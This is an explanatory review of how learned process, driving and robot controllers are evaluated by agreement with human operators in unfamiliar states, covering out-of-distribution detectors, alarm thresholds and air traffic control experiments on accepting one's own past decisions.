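# Agreement between learned controllers and human operators in out-of-distribution states: how it is measured and what it says about safety

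## Learned controllers, operator logs and the question of agreement

A controller is a system that reads the condition of a machine, an industrial process or a patient and uses it to set, for example, how far a valve opens, how hard a car brakes or how much of a drug goes into a drip. Engineers have traditionally written the rule behind those settings themselves. A learned controller's rule comes from data, very often records of people doing the job. Developers then commonly judge the controller by how closely its actions match what a human operator would do. This agreement is easy to compute when the human's action is already on file. It is harder to establish in out-of-distribution states, the conditions that appear rarely or never in the records, where accidents tend to start.

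### States, actions, policies and logs

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a simplified version of an operator's task, setting the cooling valve on a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat. The state is what the operator or controller knows about the system at one moment, here a temperature and a concentration. The action is the valve setting. The same action in the same state can lead to different new states. In the example, a high coolant flow at medium temperature cools the reactor with 90% probability and, because of a disturbance, leaves its state unchanged with 10%.

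A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. For example, "open the valve wide above 355 K, otherwise leave it half open" is a policy, but a timetable of valve settings drawn up in the morning is not, because the settings don't depend on the temperature. Operators also have policies, mostly unwritten. Probabilities are useful for describing them because the same operator may act differently on two visits to the same state.

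A log records the states that occurred, and the actions taken in them, while humans or earlier automatic systems were in control. One line might hold a time, a temperature of 352 K and a valve position of 60% open. Real logs hold many more values per line. In *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Japanese oil company ENEOS counts 930 sensors and 24 key operating factors on a single distillation unit. Twenty-four factors with only three levels each make about 282 billion combinations, whereas one record a minute for twenty years makes about ten million lines. Many of the combinations are physically impossible, but the gap is so large that many possible states could still be missing from the log.

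A state is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a particular log. Heavy frost, for example, is OOD for a log from a plant that has never had it, but not for one from a plant where it is routine. Developers also need to know the log's coverage, which is how often a given state and action appear together in it. A log may contain many records of a hot reactor but none of a hot reactor with the cooling valve shut, because no operator would try that.

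### Two ways of learning from a log

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the logged action from the state. It treats the operator's action as the right answer and ignores what happened afterwards. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, write the quantity that training makes small as

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

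This loss is an average over the log $\mathcal{D}$, and it falls as the policy gives a higher probability to the operators' actions. Suppose the log holds ten visits to the same hot state, and the operator opened the valve wide on eight of them and halfway on two. A policy that gives those actions 80% and 20% has a loss of 0.50 (with natural logarithms). An even split has a loss of 0.69, and a policy that is 99% sure of the wide setting has a loss of 0.93. Training therefore settles on the operators' own mixture. A state missing from the log adds no term to the average, so the loss does not directly determine what the policy does there. The policy's output in that state depends on how the fitted function extends from the states in the log.

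The other route is reinforcement learning from recorded data, or offline reinforcement learning. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as reinforcement learning that uses previously collected data and collects no more. Here outcomes count. Developers attach a reward to each step, a number that is high when things go well, and training looks for the policy with the highest total. Most methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$. In the basic method, training moves each estimate towards

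$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward in the log and $s'$ the state that followed.

The maximum causes the difficulty because it runs over every possible action in $s'$, including those that no operator took there. If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the operators' usual action in the next state has a value of 10, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. But if the fitted function, with no data to correct it, assigns a value of 50 to shutting the valve, the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, and the policy learns to favour actions based on a benefit that does not exist. Ordinary reinforcement learning would correct the error by trying the action. Offline, nobody can test such a prediction, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Many methods therefore keep the policy close to the data. Implicit Q-learning, which Durkin and colleagues use, never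 evaluates an action outside the log.

A policy can improve on the people it learned from. It cannot learn operations that are absent from the data, but *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) explains that training can join the good stretches of different runs into one better run. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of learning at four large coal-fired power plants in China. They first fitted a simulator to historical operating data, then trained a combustion policy on that data and filtered simulator output.

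Durkin, Stolte and colleagues trained a cloned policy and an implicit Q-learning policy on the same logs from a simulated polymerisation reactor. Simple automatic controllers produced the logs, with 100 runs of 100 hours for each of three tasks. Their tunings were drawn at random to imitate the uneven practice of a real plant. On a scale where the worst logged run scores 0 and the best 100, the logged runs averaged 44.5, the cloned policy 39.5 and the implicit Q-learning policy 92.0. On the hardest task the cloned policy scored 4.7, while the logged runs averaged 41.4, probably because the data consisted mostly of slow corrections and the policy reproduced them. No human took part, and the policies were tested in the same simulator that produced the logs, so the figures illustrate the two methods but are weak evidence about a working plant.

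A cloned policy that disagrees with the operators has missed its training target. A policy trained on rewards may disagree because it has found something better or because it overvalues an action that nobody tried, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the disagreement alone.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Return to the cooling valve. At 14:00 the log shows the operator setting it to 60%. A developer feeds the 14:00 state to the controller, which gives 70%, and notes a difference of ten points. The next comparison uses the 14:15 state from the log, the one that followed from the operator's 60%. This is an open-loop test: the controller proposes actions on recorded states, and its actions change nothing. In a closed-loop test the reactor, real or simulated, receives the 70%. By 14:15 it is cooler than in the log, and the controller has to deal with that. (Control engineers also use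 "open loop" for a fixed sequence of settings that takes no account of the state, which is a separate idea.)

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, distinguish open-loop tests, which score a driving policy in the states that the human driver produced, from closed-loop tests, which score it in the states that the policy itself produces. Open-loop tests are easy to repeat and to run on very large logs, but they cannot measure how well the policy recovers from its own mistakes. Closed-loop simulation can measure this, but it takes more computing, and its results depend on how closely the simulator resembles real roads. Some benchmarks fall between the two. NAVSIM, for example, scores a planned path for safety and progress inside a recorded scene, where the surrounding traffic does not react.

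A butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, went through several of these stages. Operators there had been adjusting two valves on a distillation column about every fifteen minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers first trained a controller on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. In January 2022 the controller took over the valves directly and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, inside rule-based limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that operators telephoned several times during those weeks to ask whether they should stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa supplied the controller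 and sponsored the Control Global article, so the evidence of success comes from the vendor. The calls still show that the operators treated an unfamiliar action as a possible sign of danger, which is also the reasoning behind a formal agreement test.

### Why developers compare controllers with people

Ideally, a developer would run the controller in a faithful simulator or on the real system and score the results, but often there is no trustworthy simulator. Durkin and colleagues note that detailed dynamic models of chemical plants are expensive to build and maintain, that most processes therefore have none, and that real plants behave in ways the models fail to capture. Surgery has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, a study of low blood pressure during operations, had no simulated environment in which to test its policy. It instead evaluated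 the policy by how accurately it predicted the physicians' actions and by off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from data gathered under another.

Developers usually cannot experiment on the real system. *SMPL* (2022) provides simulated factories for research, partly because training on live production lines is too dangerous and expensive. In medicine, *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. To gather training data, engineers would have to give the drug to some patients at random, withhold it from others and follow both groups. The follow-up is laborious, but the main barrier is ethical. The same barrier applies to human doctors, which is why clinical trials have strict oversight. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) stresses that developers need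 some evidence that a new treatment policy may be better than current practice before they can try it on anyone. They look for that evidence in existing records.

Even a perfect simulator would leave open what counts as good behaviour. In the polymerisation reactor, the policy earned points for closing the gap to the target and lost 1,000 for a thermal runaway, a reaction that heats itself out of control. The size of that penalty reflects a judgement about how much slow production is acceptable to avoid one runaway, and another team could defend a different figure. Rewards are even harder to design in medicine. *Smart Imitator* observes that death is infrequent, delayed and hard to trace to any one decision by a clinician, while intermediate rewards need extensive expert input and often don't carry over to other settings. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* lists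 comparison with expert policies as one way to validate a controller when rewards are this hard to design. Clinicians have presumably weighed the competing aims already, so the developer can use their decisions without writing the trade-off as a formula.

Regulation and staffing both encourage comparisons between learned controllers and human operators. New United Nations regulations require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). A car could meet that standard while braking earlier than most people would. Comparing individual actions is a narrower test, but developers can run it on logs before the car reaches a road. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) describes start-ups and product changes in process plants that depend on a handful of expert operators, many of them close to retirement. The plants' owners want to keep these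 operators' knowledge, much of which survives in the logs.

### From agreement to safety

Developers also use agreement as evidence of safety. *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* evaluates "safety and acceptability" partly by reporting that most of the policy's doses were close to those clinicians gave. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, which studies drugs that remove excess fluid from breathless patients, compares the policy's disagreement with the average clinician to the disagreement among clinicians. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) say researchers in their field often assume that a small imitation loss is a good proxy for safe deployment. They test this assumption on a simulated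 nuclear reactor, with an optimisation program in place of the human expert.

The reference action is the human action, or set of acceptable actions, that developers compare with the controller's action. Agreement, or match, is how close the controller's action is to the reference action under a stated measure. Bloor and colleagues express safety as $\mathbb{P}[x_t \in \mathbb{X}_t] \ge 1 - \delta_t$, which requires the state $x_t$ at each time step to lie within an allowed set $\mathbb{X}_t$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta_t$. In the polymerisation reactor, where runaway begins at about 365 K, the allowed set might be all temperatures below that, and $\delta_t$ might be one in a thousand.

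The inference from agreement to safety then has five premises.

1. The states in the test are the rare ones that matter. For the cooling valve these might be a failed coolant pump or a contaminated feed, as opposed to another thousand quiet afternoons.
2. A definite human action exists for each of those states. Someone can state what a competent operator would do with the valve, as a single setting or as a range.
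3. The measure of difference between controller and human is small for harmless differences and large for dangerous ones. Two settings that both hold the temperature should come out as close even if they lie 20 percentage points apart. If only one of two settings prevents a runaway, they should come out as far apart even if the gap is 3 points.
4. Agreement at single states carries over to the states that the controller itself brings about. Some of these will be off-trajectory states, OOD states that arise because the controller's own earlier actions differed from the human's.
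5. The human action in those states is safe. What the operator does after the pump fails keeps the reactor below 365 K.

The conclusion is that the controller is safe in those states. The first three premises, together with a good score on the test, establish that the controller acts much as a human would at the moments tested. The fourth extends this from separate moments to a whole sequence of events with the controller in command, and the fifth links acting as a human would to acting safely. None of the five follows from the others, so each needs its own evidence.

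## What makes a state out-of-distribution, and how it is detected

Detectors help developers find rare states in which to test a controller. They can also warn a supervisor when a controller in service enters an unfamiliar state. A detector compares a state with a log, gives less familiar states higher scores, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen level. How well it detects an unfamiliar state depends on why that state is missing from the log.

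### Four kinds of out-of-distribution state

A *rare state* appears only a few times in the log. If a plant's coolant pump failed three times in twenty years, the log holds three examples of how operators responded. An evaluator can compare a controller's actions with those three responses, but three are too few to show how much competent operators vary. Developers of driving systems search their recordings for rare scenes and build tests from them.

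A *new situation* is a state that never appears in the log. Suppose the plant changes supplier and the new feed contains an impurity that speeds up the reaction. No operator has dealt with this impurity, so the log contains no human action to compare with the controller's.

An *off-trajectory state* arises from the controller's own earlier actions, even if nothing unusual happens around it. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from simulated start-ups of a polymerisation reactor. The automatic controllers that produced the logged data each kept a running total of their past errors. During start-up these controllers hit the limits of their settings, which froze the total. Under the learned controller the total kept growing, so it reached values that no logged run contained that early.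 *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the process more generally, attributing some failures of learned robots to prediction errors that compound in states the policy itself brought about. An open-loop test never reaches those states.

The last kind is a *look-alike state*, which seems familiar because what makes it unusual is not recorded. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes a car trained in a simulator that has no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car registers an ambulance as a big white car and drives on when it should pull over. No detector can tell the ambulance from an ordinary big white car using the recorded values, because they are the same for both.

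A person who sees the ambulance can reveal the problem by objecting to the car's action. One objection proves that the observation is unsafe for this controller, but without one, the observation could still be unsafe after any number of approvals. If one in 200 big white vehicles is an ambulance, an observer who checks 100 of them has a 61% chance of seeing no ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a model on such feedback to predict where objections are likely. This works only if the missing circumstance is correlated with something recorded, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

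### Naming the log, and the action

Retraining a controller on new data changes which states count as OOD. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots for shops, includes a tool that measures how far the robot's current state lies from the data used to train its current policy. After the developers add recordings from a new shop and retrain, that distance can be smaller for the same posture in front of the same shelf. A claim that a controller "agrees with operators in OOD states" therefore means little unless its author specifies which training data the states were compared with.

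A controller can also take an unfamiliar action in a familiar state. In the 100 logged start-ups that Chan and colleagues used, the coolant temperature stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, although a controller could set it anywhere from 280 to 400 K. The reactor's target temperature was 350 K, so the log covers states near 350 K well, but never with the coolant at 400 K.

One controller chose the action with the highest predicted reward and ignored how uncertain the prediction was. In 13 of 15 simulated runs, it set the coolant to 400 K after a median of ten hours, and the reactor went into thermal runaway. Subtracting three standard deviations of the prediction from each action's predicted reward made the controller less likely to choose poorly supported actions, and with this change none of the 15 runs failed.

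An agreement test can register the disagreement in such a case because the log records an action for the state, but the log does not show what 400 K would do. A detector that scores only the state would miss the first bad move and respond only once the reactor had begun to heat up.

### Density and distance

The most direct detector estimates the density of the log, meaning how often it contains states like the present one. The simplest version divides the possible states into cells and counts the records in each. Ten bands of temperature and ten of pressure make 100 cells, so ten million records put an average of 100,000 in each. With seven variables there are ten million cells and an average of one record in each. With more variables, most cells are empty, and a fitted function has to fill the gaps by assumption. *InFeR* (2025), which studies robots that navigate by camera, fits a normalising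 flow, a neural network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple bell-shaped one whose probabilities are easy to compute. It uses the estimated likelihood of an image as the score. Even an accurate density measures rarity and does not measure danger, so three pump failures and three visits by a television crew could get the same score.

Measuring the distance to the nearest logged states does not require fitting a distribution. Chan and colleagues rescale every variable so that different units, such as kelvins and kilograms, count equally. They then find the ten training records closest to the present state and action, and average the ten distances. They compute the same average for each record in logged runs kept out of training, and set the cut-off at the 99th percentile. A state-action pair whose average distance exceeds the cut-off counts as outside the log's support.

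This test has two weaknesses. It gives a gap in a harmless variable the same weight as an equal gap in a critical one. Because it averages over ten records, it can also flag a rare state that has human examples. If a pump failure has only three close records, the other seven neighbours are farther away and may push the average over the cut-off.

Rescaling variables one by one also does not account for how they move together. Suppose that temperature in a vessel has a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 2, pressure has a mean of 5 bar and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between them is 0.9, so pressure normally rises with temperature. If the vessel shows 62 °C and 4.9 bar, each reading is only one standard deviation from its mean, but temperature is high while pressure is low. A leak or a faulty sensor could produce this combination.

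The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. With $x$ for the state, $\mu$ for the mean of the log and $\Sigma$ for its covariance matrix (a table of how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together), the squared distance is

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

For two variables measured in standard deviations from their means, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with correlation $\rho$, this becomes

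$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

At 62 °C and 4.9 bar, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so the squared distance is (1 + 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 20. At 62 °C and 5.1 bar, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both 1, so the squared distance is (1 − 1.8 + 1) / 0.19, or about 1.05. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that this squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution when the data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. For two variables, 99% of states then fall below a cut-off of 9.21. The vessel at 5.1 bar is well below this cut-off, and about 59% of ordinary states would lie further out. Only about one in 22,000 would lie as far out as the vessel at 4.9 bar.

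*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for comparing detectors, lists two main limitations of the method: it is sensitive to the covariance estimate, and it assumes that the data form a rough ellipse. Plant data often don't. If a unit spends half its time near 50 °C for one product and half near 70 °C for another, the mean is 60 °C, and a reading of 60 °C gets a distance of zero even though the unit never runs there. The shop-robot tool from *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* avoids this by fitting several clusters and measuring the distance to the nearest one.

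### Reconstruction and disagreement

Some detectors use a model's errors as the score. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds the original from them. Developers train it on the log, expecting it to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, but *OOD-RL-Bench* warns that it can rebuild some of them too well. Chan and colleagues used the rebuilding error as a penalty on unfamiliar actions, with mixed results. With a reward model built from decision trees, the penalty reduced failures from 4 of 15 runs to none. With a reward model based on a Gaussian process, predictions became flat far from the log, so the rebuilding error determined the action almost alone, and all 15 runs ended in thermal runaway. The autoencoder was the same in both cases, and its error was a useful guide only while the reactor stayed near the data.

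A developer can also train several models (an ensemble) on the same log, varying the random start or the order of examples, and measure how much their outputs differ. The models usually agree where the log has many examples, because they were all trained to match those examples. Three copies of a valve controller might give 59%, 60% and 61% in an ordinary hot state, and 20%, 55% and 90% in a state far from the log. But models of the same design can extend the same pattern beyond the data and agree on a wrong setting. They would also agree about the ambulance, because they all receive the same incomplete description.

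Ensembles can raise unnecessary alarms when the log contains more than one good action for the same state. If people steered left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, two well-trained models in the ensemble may propose opposite turns. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing each model's full distribution of possible actions, so two models that both allow left and right count as agreeing.

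### Setting the alarm level

Chi-squared cut-offs require Gaussian data, and most other scores have no natural scale. Developers could tune the alarm threshold on recorded failures, but those are dangerous to collect from real robots. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) therefore treats failure detection as OOD detection over time and trains only on successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also uses successful runs to set the threshold $\lambda$. Its detector raises an alarm when the score $f(w_t)$, computed from the latest stretch of observations and actions $w_t$, exceeds $\lambda$.

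Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose that level. Suppose a developer has 50 successful runs and accepts false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs. The developer records the highest score in each run, sorts the 50 values from lowest to highest, and uses the 46th as the alarm level. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among these values. Five of those positions are above the alarm level, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, just under 10%. The data need not be Gaussian. With only ten runs, the chance of a false alarm is 1/11 even if the developer uses the highest value as the alarm level.

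The guarantee covers successful runs under unchanged conditions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) notes that the guarantee measures how well a detector recognises successes, and that a similar bound on missed failures would require failure data. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the guarantee while missing about 90% of failures.

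### The rice-scooping robot

Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, examined Mahalanobis distance on a robot that scoops rice from one bowl into another. An operator used a virtual-reality controller to guide the robot through 60 full demonstrations. The team trained policies by behaviour cloning on the first 20, the first 40 and all 60. They also ran the 20-demonstration policy with the operator ready to take over when the robot was heading for trouble, such as a spill. They recorded 20 takeovers, added them to the training data and retrained the policy, then repeated the process with the new policy and 20 more takeovers. They tested each of the five resulting policies in ten 45-second trials, with the bowls in different places.

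| Training data | Rice moved per trial, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 20 full demonstrations | 4.0 ± 4.0 g |
| 40 full demonstrations | 19.8 ± 12.9 g |
| 20 full demonstrations, 20 takeovers | 35.4 ± 11.0 g |
| 60 full demonstrations | 41.0 ± 13.5 g |
| 20 full demonstrations, 40 takeovers | 49.2 ± 9.4 g |

The operator alone decided when to take over. The team computed the distances afterwards, from observations in the 50 scoring trials. Each observation consisted of 1,056 numbers that the policy had extracted from camera images and the robot's pose, and the reference data were the demonstrations behind that same policy. The weakest policy had the highest average distance, and more demonstrations brought the average down. Among the better policies the distance was less informative. The policy trained on 60 full demonstrations and the one trained on 20 plus 40 takeovers had similar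 distances, although the latter moved 20% more rice. (With ten trials each, part of that difference may be chance.)

In one trial, the two stronger policies started at a distance of about 40, and the better of the two stayed below 100. The weakest policy peaked at around 160 about 25 seconds in, when the spoon moved outside the target bowl and the robot got stuck there until the end. This fits the idea that a large distance is a sign of trouble. But the distance for the stronger policies also peaked at the end of the trial, when the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera.

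Ingelhag and colleagues conclude that the distance successfully identifies undesirable states, but a single detailed trial is weak evidence for that. They set no alarm level and don't report how many failures one would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. An alarm at 100 would have caught the stuck robot, but that number comes from looking at the same trial. The three policies also used different reference data and different learned descriptions of the scene, so a distance of 160 for one can't be compared directly with 40 for another. The chi-squared cut-off would not have helped either. For 1,056 Gaussian variables, 99% of distances fall below about 34, and the successful policies began the trial at 40, so they would have set off the alarm immediately.

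### Whether detectors predict failure

Larger tests suggest that unfamiliarity and failure are only loosely related. In the 2025 study, Römer and colleagues compared detectors on three simulated tasks and two with real robots. They changed the sizes of blocks, the starting pose of a chair and the way a rope bent, and recorded which runs still succeeded. They prefer a measure that gives more credit for earlier alarms, but they also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that a detector flags and the share of successes that it does not flag. Random guessing would score 50%.

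A detector based on distance to the nearest cluster had an average balanced accuracy of 61%, and it flagged 76% of the successful runs. A density detector scored 69%, but it reached 92% when the robot had to push a chair and only 55% when it had to push a T-shaped block. A detector's accuracy on one task is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

The team's own system, FIPER, combines two signals: how unfamiliar the scene is and how scattered the policy's proposed actions are. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on successful runs, then measures the copy's error on new scenes. FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals are high, and its balanced accuracy was 78%. It caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successful runs, but the thresholds it used do not carry the conformal guarantee. With a stricter type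 of threshold that does, it caught 72% of failures and raised no alarm on 84% of successful runs, for the same balanced accuracy. The team also chose the type of threshold, and the length of time over which to add up scores, by performance on these same five tasks, so results on a new task would probably be somewhat worse.

False alarms are a common complaint about OOD-based detectors. *PREFAIL* (2026), which studies robots that lift and place objects, finds that these detectors tend to declare a run a failure early and with too much confidence. One likely reason is that most of them score the whole camera image. An unfamiliar pan in the background, for example, may not affect how the robot should put a bowl on a plate.

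The ensemble method of 2026 uses the proposed actions instead. In its evaluation, which placed fruit and pans in the background of the real-robot tasks, Römer and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 72%, against 64% for the best competing detector, a density method. The ensemble scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms. It raised none in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for the density method. If these averages cover the same runs, the ensemble detected slightly fewer failures, about 63% against about 70%. Larger ensembles were more accurate, with four models scoring 78% on the real robots and two scoring 73%, but with four models each decision took about two and a half times as long as with the policy alone. As with FIPER, the evaluators had designed the winning method.

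Results from process control are similar. Chan and colleagues measured the share of steps in the first 20 hours that their nearest-neighbour test classified as outside the log, and counted a run as a failure if its total reward was below 6,000. Controllers that spent 80% of that time outside the log failed in at least 13 of 15 runs. Intermediate shares predicted failure poorly. One controller spent 45% of its early steps outside the log and failed in 4 of 15 runs, while another spent 48% outside and never failed. Of the 100 logged runs, which are inside the log by construction, 4 also failed.

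A detector's alarms are therefore a poor substitute for a list of dangerous states in an agreement test. Many of the flagged states would be new but harmless, and states already in the log can still be dangerous. An evaluator who wants to include a pump failure has to choose it for its possible effects on the reactor, and then find out how a competent operator would respond.

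## What counts as the human action

A controller's agreement score can depend on which operator the evaluator asks. Suppose a reactor's main coolant pump fails and a smaller backup takes over. One qualified operator would open the cooling valve fully and watch the temperature, while another would leave the valve alone and stop the feed. Both responses might keep the reactor safe, but a controller that copies one operator will disagree with the other.

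### Five possible references

"The human action" can mean at least five things. The simplest is what the operator on duty did, such as opening the valve to 80% and stopping the feed four minutes later. This reference takes almost no effort to obtain from the log, and it is the right one for a controller meant to assist a particular person. But it is a single sample, and the same operator might have chosen 90% on another night. It is also impossible to tell from the log whether the action was a considered decision or a slip.

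An evaluator could instead use what most operators do. If 12 of 20 operators would respond to the pump failure by opening the valve fully, 5 by opening it to 80%, and 3 by stopping the feed at once, then opening the valve fully counts as the human action. Using the most common action filters out personal habits, which helps if the controller has to work alongside many people. The average action can be useless. If half of a group of drivers steers left around an obstacle and half steers right, the average path goes straight into it. The most common action can also be wrong, as when most clinicians choose a treatment that is hazardous for a particular patient.

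Using the best operator's action as the reference sets a higher standard, and it suits plants that want to preserve the knowledge of experts close to retirement. But the best operator is hard to identify. Many operators will never have dealt with a pump failure, and one who handled a single failure well may have been lucky. People may also disagree about what "best" means. In air traffic control, for example, the shortest detour often leaves a smaller margin between aircraft than a longer one.

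Written procedures help catch clear violations and often cover rare emergencies that somebody foresaw. They offer little help with an impurity that nobody has met before. They also leave many choices open. For example, trainee air traffic controllers in the UK must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and many turns and climbs would achieve that.

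Finally, the reference can be the set of actions that a qualified person would accept. For the pump failure, the set might include stopping the feed at once, or opening the valve beyond 75% and stopping the feed within five minutes. A controller that opens the valve to 90% and stops the feed after three minutes matches none of the 20 operators exactly, but its response is in the set. This reference is the best one for questions about safety because it doesn't penalise harmless differences. It takes a lot of expert work, since experts have to judge actions that nobody took, but some driving benchmarks approximate it by having people rate several possible paths through a scene.

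### The MUFASA experiment

An experiment with air traffic controllers showed how far the first and last of these references can differ for the same person. It was part of MUFASA, a European research project on air traffic control automation, and tested whether controllers would accept their own past decisions if they believed a machine had proposed them. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the design in detail.

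Sixteen volunteers from the control centre at Shannon, Ireland, took part. Twelve handled en-route traffic (aircraft cruising between airports), three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one worked in a tower. In the simulator, they had to keep aircraft apart and direct each one to its exit point. All aircraft flew at the same altitude, so participants could only turn them or change their speed. Each two-minute scenario contained one planned conflict, a pair of aircraft on course to pass too close.

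In the first week, participants solved sixteen scenarios without advice. The researchers had built these scenarios from four traffic patterns, rotating each one and renaming its entry and exit points to produce four versions. Each participant therefore met the same conflict four times without being told it was the same. The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advice.

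In the final week, the same people faced the scenarios again, with advice they believed was automated. Half of the advice was the participant's own earlier solution, which Westin calls "conformal" advice, a term unrelated to conformal prediction. The other half was a colleague's solution to the same conflict that used a different aircraft, type of change or direction. Participants had fifteen seconds to accept or reject the advice, and after a rejection they could solve the conflict as they liked. The researchers told them that the advice would always work but might not be the best solution. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had not recognised their own solutions.

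| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Mean response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Mean time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Mean time when rejecting | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

The differences in acceptance and overall response time were both statistically significant (p = 0.005 and p = 0.007). People were more willing to accept advice that resembled their own past decisions, and they decided faster. Yet they still turned down about a quarter of those decisions. The project page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives the number of rejections as 61 out of 256, or 23.8%. Westin gives 64 out of 256, which fits the 75.0% acceptance rate. (These totals imply 32 pieces of advice per participant, although Westin describes only sixteen advised runs each.)

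Accepting or rejecting a proposed solution does not show which action a participant would have chosen. A participant might reject a 15-degree right turn and then turn the same aircraft right by 10 degrees, which most measures would count as close agreement. Participants also accepted 145 of the 256 solutions taken from colleagues, all of which differed from their own.

An agreement test that used each person's earlier action as the reference would have failed those 145 solutions and passed the 64 that participants rejected. Its results would therefore have contradicted the participants' decisions on 209 of 512 pieces of advice, or 41%. That percentage would not apply to a real controller, because the researchers deliberately made half the advice different. But it shows that a test can miss many acceptable actions if it compares a controller with a single earlier choice.

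Acceptance is also an imperfect reference for the human action. Participants accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that time pressure may have led them to accept advice without fully evaluating it.

### Why people rejected their own solutions

The project team considered two main explanations. People may solve the same conflict differently from one occasion to the next, or they may dislike advice from any source, human or machine. A general dislike of advice could explain why participants rejected some of their own solutions, but not why they rejected more of their colleagues'.

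Westin expected participants to dismiss the most unfamiliar advice quickly, but they took longer to reject colleagues' solutions than their own. He suspects that some of the supposedly conformal solutions did not represent how the participant normally worked. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a later account by the same team (Westin, Borst and Hilburn), adds that some of these solutions were averages of a participant's repeated attempts, not exact replays. Some participants may therefore have rejected an action they never took.

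The follow-up project, MUFASA 2, tested fourteen Swedish air traffic controllers, nine of them trainees. Each participant solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with other scenarios in between. Whether they counted as consistent depended on how the researchers described a solution. Six participants consistently chose the same aircraft, and seven consistently turned an aircraft to the right, but only three did both.

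Another description covered only whether the aircraft that the participant moved first went behind the other or in front of it. Seven participants sent it behind at least three times out of four, four sent it in front at least three times, and three did each twice. Three out of four is a weak standard, because someone choosing at random would meet it 62.5% of the time. About nine of the fourteen participants would therefore look consistent by chance, compared with the eleven who did. Ten participants did the same thing all four times under at least one description, which is better evidence of consistency, although trying four descriptions makes a chance match more likely.

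Each of the five experienced participants consistently chose to pass either behind or in front, but they did not all make the same choice. Across the experiments in his dissertation, Westin found that people were more consistent in their general strategy than in the direction or exact size of a turn. An evaluator who records only the strategy will therefore find more agreement than one who compares headings in degrees.

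The follow-up also found a gap between what people did and what they said they would do. Seven participants had consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. When asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, no participant gave that answer, and four said they would send B behind A. A questionnaire would therefore have produced different reference actions from a log of the same people's actions.

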